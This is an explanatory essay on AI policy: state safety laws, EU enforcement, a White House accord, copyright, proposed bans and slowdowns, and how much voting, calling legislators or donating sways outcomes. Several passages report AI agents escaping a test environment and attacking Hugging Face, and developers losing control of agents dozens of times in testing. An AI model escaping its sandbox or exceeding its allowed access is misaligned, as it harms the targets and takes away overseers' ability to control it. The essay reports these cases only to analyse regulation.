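Published safety frameworks are weak evidence that the laws work, because most large developers already had them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI testing group METR, dates the first to September 2023. Twenty companies eventually promised to publish one under an agreement from a 2024 summit in Seoul, and twelve had done so by December 2025, before SB 53 took effect. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the reporting page run by California's emergency office, Cal OES, acknowledges that major developers had voluntarily made this standard practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the laws and the companies' policies as developing together, so the companies may have partly influenced legislators.

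Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53. More importantly, a developer can now face a fine for breaking its own framework, whereas it could ignore or withdraw a voluntary policy. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

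In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Under that law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Illinois has a similar definition, so its 72-hour reporting deadline probably wouldn't have applied.

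Outsiders also cannot yet see how many incidents have been reported to California. The state will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). This is a problem because the law's main purpose, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), is to produce evidence for later policy.

The EU has received incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed, so rules on monitoring may matter more than shorter reporting deadlines.

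The EU's AI Office began enforcement in late August by asking leading developers about safety and asking more than 30 other companies for missing summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers had already been required to publish those summaries for new models for a year. The legal duty alone evidently hadn't made these companies comply, though some may do so now that they face fines.

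California's first big case relies on older, general laws. On 16 November its attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face attack. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then the company had publicly reported only 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

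California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be only $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state also wants an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. Such an order could change how OpenAI develops its models far more than the fine would.

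No developer is widely known to have delayed a release because of the three state laws. Two have yet to take effect, and the third doesn't require anyone's approval. But the laws have made it easier to demand stricter rules. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI now wants SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and testing. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes recommendations Newsom published on 18 November that go further, with safety standards set by the state, emergency shutdowns and possible caps on AI systems that design their own successors.

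### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement on AI safety. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes promises about internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

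The accord calls for an outside auditor, which California does not require. But if a company dismisses its auditor or ignores the findings, nobody can take it to court under the accord. In Illinois, large developers will have to publish a redacted copy of their audit report, and from 2028 the attorney general will be able to seek a fine if one has no audit. Publicity might still make companies keep their promises under the accord, and the accord can take effect sooner than the Illinois audits. An audit that a company wouldn't otherwise have commissioned would be the first good evidence that the accord matters.

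### Copyright and the price of training data

Copyright law helps determine which text, images and music developers may use for training, and at what price. It is a hard case for the few-levers argument because one court ruling could make training data, an essential input, more expensive for every developer, or barely affect any of them.

So far, copyright law seems to have had little effect on the largest developers. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could legally train on books, including printed copies it had bought and scanned, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. The four big technology companies plan to spend $1.5 billion on capital projects every eighteen hours. Anthropic could also have legally bought used copies of the same books for about $10 million,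 at $20 each, before scanning costs.

AI developers would have to pay much more if courts required a licence for all training. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered an AI company three-year licences at about $5,000 a title, half for the author. At that price, five million books would cost $25 billion. A bulk discount would probably reduce this a lot, but most start-ups and universities couldn't afford even a tenth of it. Strict copyright rules might therefore affect who builds AI more than how fast the leaders develop it.

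Developers can also train in another country. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain over its image generator but dropped the claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened there. In November 2025 the court ruled that the model wasn't an illegal copy. If that ruling stands, a developer can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain. The EU has tried to prevent this by expecting any company that offers a general-purpose model there to respect EU copyright rules, wherever it trained the model. This gives companies that want European customers less reason to train elsewhere, but it doesn't affect companies willing to give up those customers.

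### Banning research towards superhuman AI

Some American politicians want to stop the most advanced AI research. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Current models already speed up AI research somewhat, and the Hugging Face attack involved unauthorised access. The bill could therefore ban some existing systems as well as future ones, depending on how many of these criteria a model must meet.

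A ban on superhuman AI could forbid companies from paying people to build it, carrying out very large training runs, or using the resulting systems internally. It could also forbid publishing the methods, although in the United States that would probably face a challenge on free-speech grounds. It couldn't do much about someone thinking at home or trying ideas on a few chips. The hardest task would be separating banned research from ordinary AI research, because a better training method may help with both a medical model and a superhuman one.

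One answer is to define the offence by its purpose. Courts already judge intent in murder and conspiracy cases, and a company that wants to build superhuman AI leaves evidence in its job adverts, plans and pitches to investors. But a company could describe the same work as building a better assistant. Another answer is to have experts review each project. According to LessWrong, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed review boards in 2012 like those that oversee medical research. These boards would resemble the committees that came out of the recombinant DNA rules, and they would have the same trouble predicting results that officials had with gain-of-function research.

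A narrower option is to let officials stop a particular project. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This avoids having to define superintelligence, but officials would need to learn of the danger in time.

Large training runs are difficult to hide at today's scale, which partly answers the usual objection that banned research would continue in secret or abroad. Assuming an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 of them about a month. Someone with eight would need nearly a thousand years. But Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly threefold a year. If that continued for five years, 100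 chips could reach the same performance in four months. A compute limit would therefore have to fall over time, unless the ban also slowed the search for better methods. It might well do so, because most researchers want to publish, get paid and avoid legal trouble.

Moving AI development abroad is easier. If the United States alone stopped, developers elsewhere could continue. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so if Chinese developers kept up their current pace, they would catch up with the best American models in about seven months and then start to pass them. It might take longer, because they have fewer chips and would have no new American models to learn from, or less time if American researchers moved to countries without a ban.

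A ban that most countries joined would avoid much of this, but negotiating it would take time. Goertzel and Pitt suggested in 2012 that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik moment", a breakthrough that made human-level AI look possible to the public. They also warned that negotiating a treaty could take much longer than getting from that breakthrough to a finished system. Someone who favours a worldwide ban therefore has a reason to work on definitions and inspection methods before the ban has enough political support to pass.

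## Whether a change would help or harm

A law can have a large effect on AI and still be a mistake. In an earlier example, a 30 percent cut in compute slowed progress by about 9 percent. Whether that slowdown helps or harms depends partly on values and partly on facts that nobody knows yet. Two people who both want AI to be safe can disagree about it, because one expects developers to use the extra time for safety research and the other expects a less careful country to take the lead.

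### How doubt reduces a policy's value

Suppose a policy will do either an amount of good, V, or an equal amount of harm, and *p* is the probability that it does good. Its expected value is

**pV − (1 − p)V = (2p − 1)V**

A policy with a 55 percent chance of doing good is therefore worth only 10 percent of what it would be worth if you were certain it would do good. At 65 percent, it is worth 30 percent. Because those ten percentage points triple the policy's value, they can matter as much as tripling your influence over the vote.

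Research won't, on average, make you more confident that a policy would help, because it may also show that the policy is harmful. It is valuable because you can stop campaigning if it does. Suppose you could either campaign for two years, or spend the first year on a study that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time and campaign in the second year only if the policy still looks good. Assume that one year of campaigning has half the effect of two.

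| Chance that the policy does good | Campaign for two years | Study for a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% of full value | 15% |
| 55% | 10% | 17.5% |
| 65% | 30% | 22.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 40% |

With these numbers, studying first is better if your starting confidence is below 60 percent. At 90 percent, the study would waste a year, because the policy would still be more likely good than bad even after an unfavourable result. A study is also much less useful if it is often wrong or if the vote is next month.

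The possible good and harm are rarely equal in size, though. If the possible harm is three times the possible good, a policy needs more than a 75 percent chance of doing good to be worth supporting. If the good is ten times the harm, a chance of about 9 percent is enough. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is over how large the possible harm is relative to the good.

### Which technology comes first

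In 2002, Bostrom proposed a different way to judge whether a change would help or harm. *Differential technological development* means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. The question becomes which technology comes first, rather than whether technology as a whole should go faster or slower. Gwern's comparison of brain emulation with AI written from scratch addressed this kind of question.

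Suppose a dangerous AI capability is five years away and the safeguard against it is six years away. Speeding up all research by 25 percent brings the capability in 4 years and the safeguard in 4.8, so the capability still comes first. Speeding up only the safeguard by 25 percent brings it in 4.8 years, just ahead of the capability. Slowing only the capability by 20 percent delays it to 6.25 years, after the safeguard, but also postpones any benefits the capability would bring.

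General measures such as research tax relief therefore do little to change the order. A general slowdown can still help if some of the protection doesn't depend on research. For example, a legislature takes about as long to pass a law whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

It is often hard to speed up safety research without also speeding up AI capabilities. A better understanding of how a model works can help people control it, but it can also help them build a more capable one. Safety researchers also need capable models to study, so slowing capabilities may delay safeguards too.

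### Three views on the pace of AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, even if AI that automates AI research starts to advance faster than people can control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all frontier AI development.

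The letter asks for the ability to slow AI development but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who disagree about a slowdown could still sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

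In September, Anthropic's chief executive, who had also signed, called for an actual slowdown. His reasons, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of more capable models might do. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two spent studying these models could greatly reduce the risk.

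In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles that include a speed limit on AI that builds AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successors. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety work. The exemption makes this a differential policy, because a new model can be used to work on safeguards before it is used to work on capabilities.

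If a developer produces a new generation of models every six months and such a wait adds to that time, 14 days would slow progress by about 7 percent, and 60 to 90 days would slow it by 25 to 33 percent. The real slowdown would be smaller than these rough upper limits, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

The US government wants AI development to stay fast. President Trump rejected the September proposal within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a policy of minimal regulation meant to keep the United States ahead of China, though the administration accepts voluntary testing. Under the September accord, companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and the committee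 overseeing their work is due to meet by 31 January 2027 (iDNES.cz, 2026, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*).

Some investors share the government's view of regulation. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the biggest threat to technology start-ups and linked those start-ups to American technological leadership. That was before the current debate about pacing, but *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a critical account, reports that their investment firm later pushed successfully for an executive order against state AI laws.

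The best argument for speed is that AI could save people who would die during a delay. Amodei accepts this. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. But 6 million is only 0.075 percent of the people now alive, so a delay that lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points would prevent more deaths than it caused. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent will easily believe a delay could do that, but someone who thinks it is one in a million can't, because the entire risk would be smaller than the required reduction.

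A third group wants developers to disclose and test what they build, however fast development goes. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois take this approach. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for an international standards body for new models, with support from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

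Testing is more clearly helpful than a slowdown because its results are useful to both supporters and opponents of slowing down. The case for a slowdown gets stronger if tests keep finding serious dangers and weaker if they don't. A law that let officials block models that fail would slow AI only where testers had found a problem.

Whether a testing requirement would help or harm depends on the quality of the tests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. The big developers already test their models before release, so a requirement to test may change little unless somebody can act on the results. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, hasn't explained why he believes the company can build advanced AI safely, or how it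 would notice that it couldn't.

### How a slowdown could backfire

A policy that slows AI may still make the world more dangerous. Opponents of a slowdown usually give one of three reasons, and how convincing each is depends on what the policy restricts.

**Hardware and ideas could build up during a ban.** Suppose a government bans larger training runs for two years, while the available compute doubles each year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. When the ban ends, a developer could train a model with 36 times the effective compute of the last one. Without the ban, developers would have reached the same level at the same time but in smaller steps, and people would have had time to find the problems at each step.

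The example assumes that hardware and methods keep improving as fast as before, which is unlikely. Companies buy chips to make money from them, and researchers find many new methods by running large experiments. If compute grew by only 25 percent a year and methods improved by 50 percent, the jump would be about 3.5-fold instead of 36-fold. The slow recovery of hard-drive prices after the Thai floods is also evidence against a full catch-up.

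A limit on chip production prevents a stockpile of chips, but ideas still accumulate. A limit on releases is the worst option for preventing a stockpile. Elon Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The capabilities would then build up inside the companies, where governments and outside researchers might not see them. This is a good reason to favour Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators who work inside developers with access similar to an employee's.

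**Rules could protect the leading companies.** David Bellamy told NPR, in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. He is a scientist at a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates, and he estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, raised a similar objection to companies privately coordinating a slowdown. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI.

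Bellamy is right that a freeze on all training would keep his institute six months behind for as long as the freeze lasted. But a limit that applied only to models beyond today's best would let his institute catch up in about six months. Anthropic's 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same scope would slow the leaders but not their smaller rivals.

Compliance costs can also favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites that dropped outside technology suppliers because of the EU's privacy law tended to keep the biggest ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, although most of the increase had disappeared by the end of 2018. The state AI laws largely avoid this problem, because most of their duties apply only to the largest developers.

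Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, thinks exempting small companies doesn't solve the problem of entrenchment. He argues that rules aimed only at the leading laboratories let those laboratories write the rules, Freedom Bunker reports. He also points out that Amodei pays a lot of attention to keeping AI under control but none to controlling the officials who could shut it down. That objection is stronger against a regulator with wide discretion than against a fixed duty to publish. Entrenchment is a serious harm if you mostly fear a few companies gaining too much power, but a small number of developers may be easier to inspect.

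**A rival could take the lead.** Suppose American developers are three years from a milestone, Chinese developers are the usual seven months behind, and a law slows the Americans by 25 percent. The Americans would then take four years instead of three. But if Chinese developers kept their pace, they would catch up after about 28 months and reach the milestone in three years and seven months. The world would gain seven months instead of twelve, and China would get there first.

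An American slowdown therefore can't produce the extra year or two that Amodei wants unless something also slows China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limiting chip sales and protecting American models from theft and copying. The chip limits could help less over time if they speed up Chinese chipmaking. He also wants the United States to negotiate with China. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze that would last until both governments could ensure that people stay in control of advanced AI.

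China's first reaction was discouraging. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Later that month the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is a start but far from an agreement on speed.

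The example probably exaggerates how easily China would overtake, because pushing the frontier is harder than following it, as Mowshowitz also argues. A short delay also gives up little of the lead. Anthropic has postponed training its next model by six weeks, which would shorten the seven-month lead by about a fifth only if every other American developer did the same. The argument about rivals is therefore strong against a long slowdown by one country, but weak against a short one or against disclosure, which barely slows anyone.

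### Acting when you can't be sure

In 2021, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, wrote that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the outcome of advanced AI. Two years later, in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), he listed policies that he thought would help, but still stressed his uncertainty. He thought the United States regulated too much in general, but made an exception for AI because so many experts saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome.

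Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) begins its list with export controls on the most capable models and required security features on advanced chips. One critic thought the chip requirement sounded like total surveillance of computing, and that it would drive activity underground and damage the reputations of the people who proposed it. So even a tentative idea can do harm, some of it before anyone adopts the idea.

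In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who had led the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, replied that people should stop being so tentative. He was defending mild policies that require a developer to get a second opinion before releasing a billion-dollar model, whether from an auditor, an insurer, a regulator or a safety researcher with legal whistleblower protection. He thought such policies clearly had positive expected value and challenged doubters to name a specific harm that could outweigh the benefits.

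His calculation depends on the good being vastly larger than the harm. He estimated that a strict version of these rules would cost the industry $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. If a life is worth $1 million, a 0.1 percent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion. So the rules would be worth a year's costs if they lowered the chance of such a disaster by about one in a million.

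That makes compliance costs almost irrelevant, but it doesn't show whether the rules would help or harm overall. The same rules might also slightly raise the chance of disaster, for instance by giving a false sense of security or by helping a less careful rival. If they were as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one, the two effects would cancel out, leaving only the cost of $1 billion a year. Green-Lowe's argument works if you think a second opinion is even very slightly more likely to prevent a disaster than to cause one. That is plausible for an audit, since it's much easier to see how an audit would catch a danger than how it would create one. It is much less obvious for a two-year pause, because the harms it could cause by backfiring are as large as its possible benefits.

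The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined a deeper version of this doubt in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost anything we do has effects that last for centuries. Helping a stranger across the road may change when she gets home, and so which children are born. We can't predict these effects, but Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless because we have no more reason to expect a bad distant result than a good one, and the possibilities cancel out.

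She is more worried about cases where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. She calls this *complex cluelessness*, and a slowdown in AI looks like an example. It could give researchers time to prevent a catastrophe, or hand the lead to someone who causes one. A person might be able to say only that *p* is between 45 and 65 percent. The policy's expected value could then be anywhere from a loss of 10 percent to a gain of 30 percent of its full value, so we can't use the formula to decide whether to support it.

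This is more a reason to prefer policies that are positive even at the pessimistic end of the range than a reason to do nothing, because leaving AI policy as it is also has large effects that nobody can foresee. If someone's range for incident reporting runs from 55 to 80 percent, the expected value is positive throughout, but their range for a national pause may include zero. They can campaign for incident reporting now and study the pause until that range narrows.

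## Votes, messages to legislators and campaign money

Even a policy that would clearly help isn't worth a year of campaigning if the year doesn't change its chances. *Marginal influence* is how much one person's effort changes the probability that a government adopts a policy:

**marginal influence = chance of adoption with your effort − chance without it**

A campaigner's influence on a bill is how much they change its chance of passing, which is different from being on the winning side. Someone who raises a bill's chance from 10 to 13 percent will probably lose, but has three times as much influence as someone who raises a popular bill's chance from 95 to 96 percent and will probably win. Campaigners rarely know these probabilities, so they tend to judge their work by whether their side won, which may mostly reflect what would have happened without them.

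Dividing the credit for a win among everyone who worked for it doesn't show how much influence each person had either. When a measure passes by one vote, any yes voter could have defeated it by switching sides, but no single voter could have reversed a thousand-vote win.

### The chance that one vote decides

Voting is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose *N* other people vote on a local measure, and your forecast for the yes share has probability density *f*. The share changes in steps of 1/*N*, so the chance of any one exact result near 50 percent is about *f*(0.5)/*N*.

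If N is even, the others may tie, and your yes vote turns the tie into a win. If N is odd, they may fall one vote short, and your vote turns the loss into a tie. Assuming that a coin toss settles ties, your vote adds half a win either way. So voting yes instead of staying at home changes the result with a probability of about

**f(0.5) / (2N)**

If a ballot measure has 20,000 voters and the forecast of its vote share follows a bell curve centred on 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the density at 50 percent is about 8. One extra vote then has a probability of about 8/40,000, or 1 in 5,000, of changing the result. A volunteer who gets 50 extra supporters to vote has about a 1 in 100 chance of changing it. Persuading an opponent to switch sides counts double, because it removes a no vote and adds a yes vote.

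These numbers depend heavily on how close the vote looks:

| Expected yes share (20,000 voters, standard deviation 5 points) | Chance that one vote changes the result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 55% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 60% | 1 in 37,000 |
| 65% | 1 in 450,000 |

The last row assumes the bell curve is accurate far from its centre, which is doubtful because forecasts sometimes miss badly. The philosopher Toby Ord found a lower limit on the chance that one vote changes the result, which requires only that the forecast have a single peak (Gelman 2024, *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*). If the underdog has a probability *q* of winning, the forecast's probability density at a 50 percent vote share must be at least 2*q*. The chance that one vote changes the result is then at least *q*/*N*, where *N* is the number of voters. For an even race with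 20,000 voters, that is at least 1 in 40,000. This limit is conservative, since the bell curve gives a chance eight times as high.

A single vote has about the same chance of deciding an election whether or not close results are recounted. Some people object that one vote never decides anything, because a very close result leads to a recount, which can change the margin by hundreds of votes. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, Al Franken trailed by 215 votes after the first count and won by 312. But one more vote slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning the recount at each of many possible margins, and these small increases add up to about the same influence a vote would have without recounts.

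The electoral college makes the chance of deciding a US presidential election harder to calculate. A vote decides the election only if the voter's state would otherwise tie and the national result depends on that state. One vote has never decided a presidential election, but *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) showed that the probability can still be estimated from election forecasts. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) reports estimates made a week before the 2008 election. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it, and voters in the four states where one vote was most likely to be decisive had about a 1 in 10 million chance. For 2016, Gelman (2016) put the chance at 1 in 2 million in Pennsylvania and close to zero in Wyoming.

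The voter in the evenly split local race therefore has 12,000 times the influence of the average presidential voter. That doesn't make the local vote more valuable, because, as Ord points out, a larger electorate lowers the chance of deciding the election but raises the number of people the result affects. A local vote on a data centre may also have little effect on AI, since developers have mostly been able to build despite local limits, whereas a president can order export controls acting alone.

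A Pennsylvania voter in the 2016 presidential election had about one four-hundredth of the local voter's influence. To make up for this in a similar election, the choice of president would have to matter 400 times as much for AI as the local measure. That is plausible if the candidates would treat AI very differently, but if both would keep the same AI policies, the president's power over AI is no reason to vote for either one.

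### Calling legislators

Far fewer people vote in a legislature, so each vote is more likely to be decisive, and any resident can try to change one. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) tested whether phone calls change legislators' votes. In 2011 a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for a bill requiring public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. The researchers randomly assigned state legislators to get no calls from the campaign, or about 22, 33 or 65.

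A consulting firm phoned people in a legislator's district, described a bill, and asked whether they would urge the legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. Legislators in the groups that got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

Sixty-five calls had no detectably greater effect than 22, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear from so few people on most subjects that even a handful of calls stands out. He expects smaller effects on well-publicised issues where the parties have taken sides, so calls about AI, a prominent election issue in 2026, may have less effect. They may still work on little-publicised details of AI bills, such as which incidents a developer must report.

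*Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates one person's influence by combining this result with an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, where about three emails per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 points. The post reduces both effects to be cautious, then uses records of past votes in Congress to estimate how often a small shift would change the outcome. It estimates that one outcome changes for every 17,000 messages in a state like Michigan, with a range from 6,200 to 130,000.

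For Congress, the model estimates 2.2 million messages, mainly because members represent many more people. Their offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so 22 calls would have been about 2 percent of one week's total. This estimate is the weaker of the two because none of the experiments in the model tested members of Congress.

In the model, every message has the same effect. But the results also allow that the first few calls in Michigan could have had nearly all the effect. If so, an early caller had much more influence than average and a late caller had almost none. Someone with ten minutes would probably do better to be among the first to call about an obscure state bill than to join a mass campaign aimed at Congress.

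Professional lobbyists may not do better. The post cites four field experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbyists' outreach had no significant effect on legislators' positions. But only three lobbyists took part, and they met each legislator only once or twice, while lobbyists usually say their influence comes from long relationships.

### Telling legislators what voters think

A campaign can also give legislators information instead of asking for a vote. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008 (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). They sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted.

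If the legislators passed the results on to colleagues, the experiment would understate the effect, because the comparison group would have changed its votes too. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2015) concluded that this had happened and that the total effect was twice as large. He then found a coding error that had made all the legislators look equally close in ideology, and wrote in a correction that there wasn't enough evidence that information had spread (Coppock, 2016). The correction doesn't change the original finding about legislators who received the results.

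A campaigner can't control what a legislator learns from a poll the way they can with a call. If most of a district wants faster AI development, an honest poll will hurt a campaign for stricter rules. A poll also adds little when the legislator already knows what voters think. It is most useful when a legislator wrongly believes supporting a policy would be unpopular at home.

### What donors get

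Donors may be able to reach people in a legislator's office whom other constituents can't. It is hard to tell whether their money is the reason, because people usually give to politicians who already agree with them and would probably meet them anyway.

Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with a 2013 experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. CREDO Action, a liberal political group, asked 191 House offices for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who planned to attend had donated to political campaigns. The group told a random third of the offices that the visitors were "local campaign donors" and told the rest only that they were "local constituents".

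| Who agreed to meet | Offices told "donors" | Offices told "constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| The member or the chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The people donors met were more senior, but donors didn't get more meetings. The top row is based on only 8 of 64 offices against 3 of 127, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

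The experiment provides little evidence about whether access changes policy. Only nine legislators added their names to the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and the House never voted on it. Donors' advantage in getting access may also depend on how scarce the official's time is. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent public records requests to American city governments and found no evidence that donors had better access. Answering a records request is routine work and often a legal duty, while a member of Congress can choose which visitors to see.

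### The AI groups in the 2026 midterms

In 2026 two networks of *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, tried to change who makes AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules, and its donors include Anthropic and Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit (2026) reported these results soon after the election:

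| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85 percent of the time, and those backed by Public First won 59 percent. But a group can raise its win rate by backing candidates who are already likely to win. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates with a 95 percent chance of winning and eight in even races. It should expect 42 winners without spending anything. If its money then raised the chances of the eight by five percentage points each, it would gain 0.4 of a seat on average, too little to detect in the total.

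Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, including some with little record on AI. Some of its money went to primaries, where a candidate can lose even if the seat is safe for the party. But in the general election, both groups mostly avoided close races. HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, reports that The Intercept analyzed campaign finance records and found that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

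Donating to a candidate in a safe seat may still buy a group access. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that the winner may be more willing to meet with the group. Its influence would then show up in meetings and bills rather than in election results.

The national swing to the Democrats makes the comparison harder still, because Republicans in close races tended to lose whether or not an AI group had helped them. In its memo *RE: Election Night 2026* (2026), The Bench counted 33 Democrats who had won or were leading in seats that President Trump had carried by at least ten points. The Bench is a Democratic group promoting its own candidates, but the size of the swing isn't in dispute.

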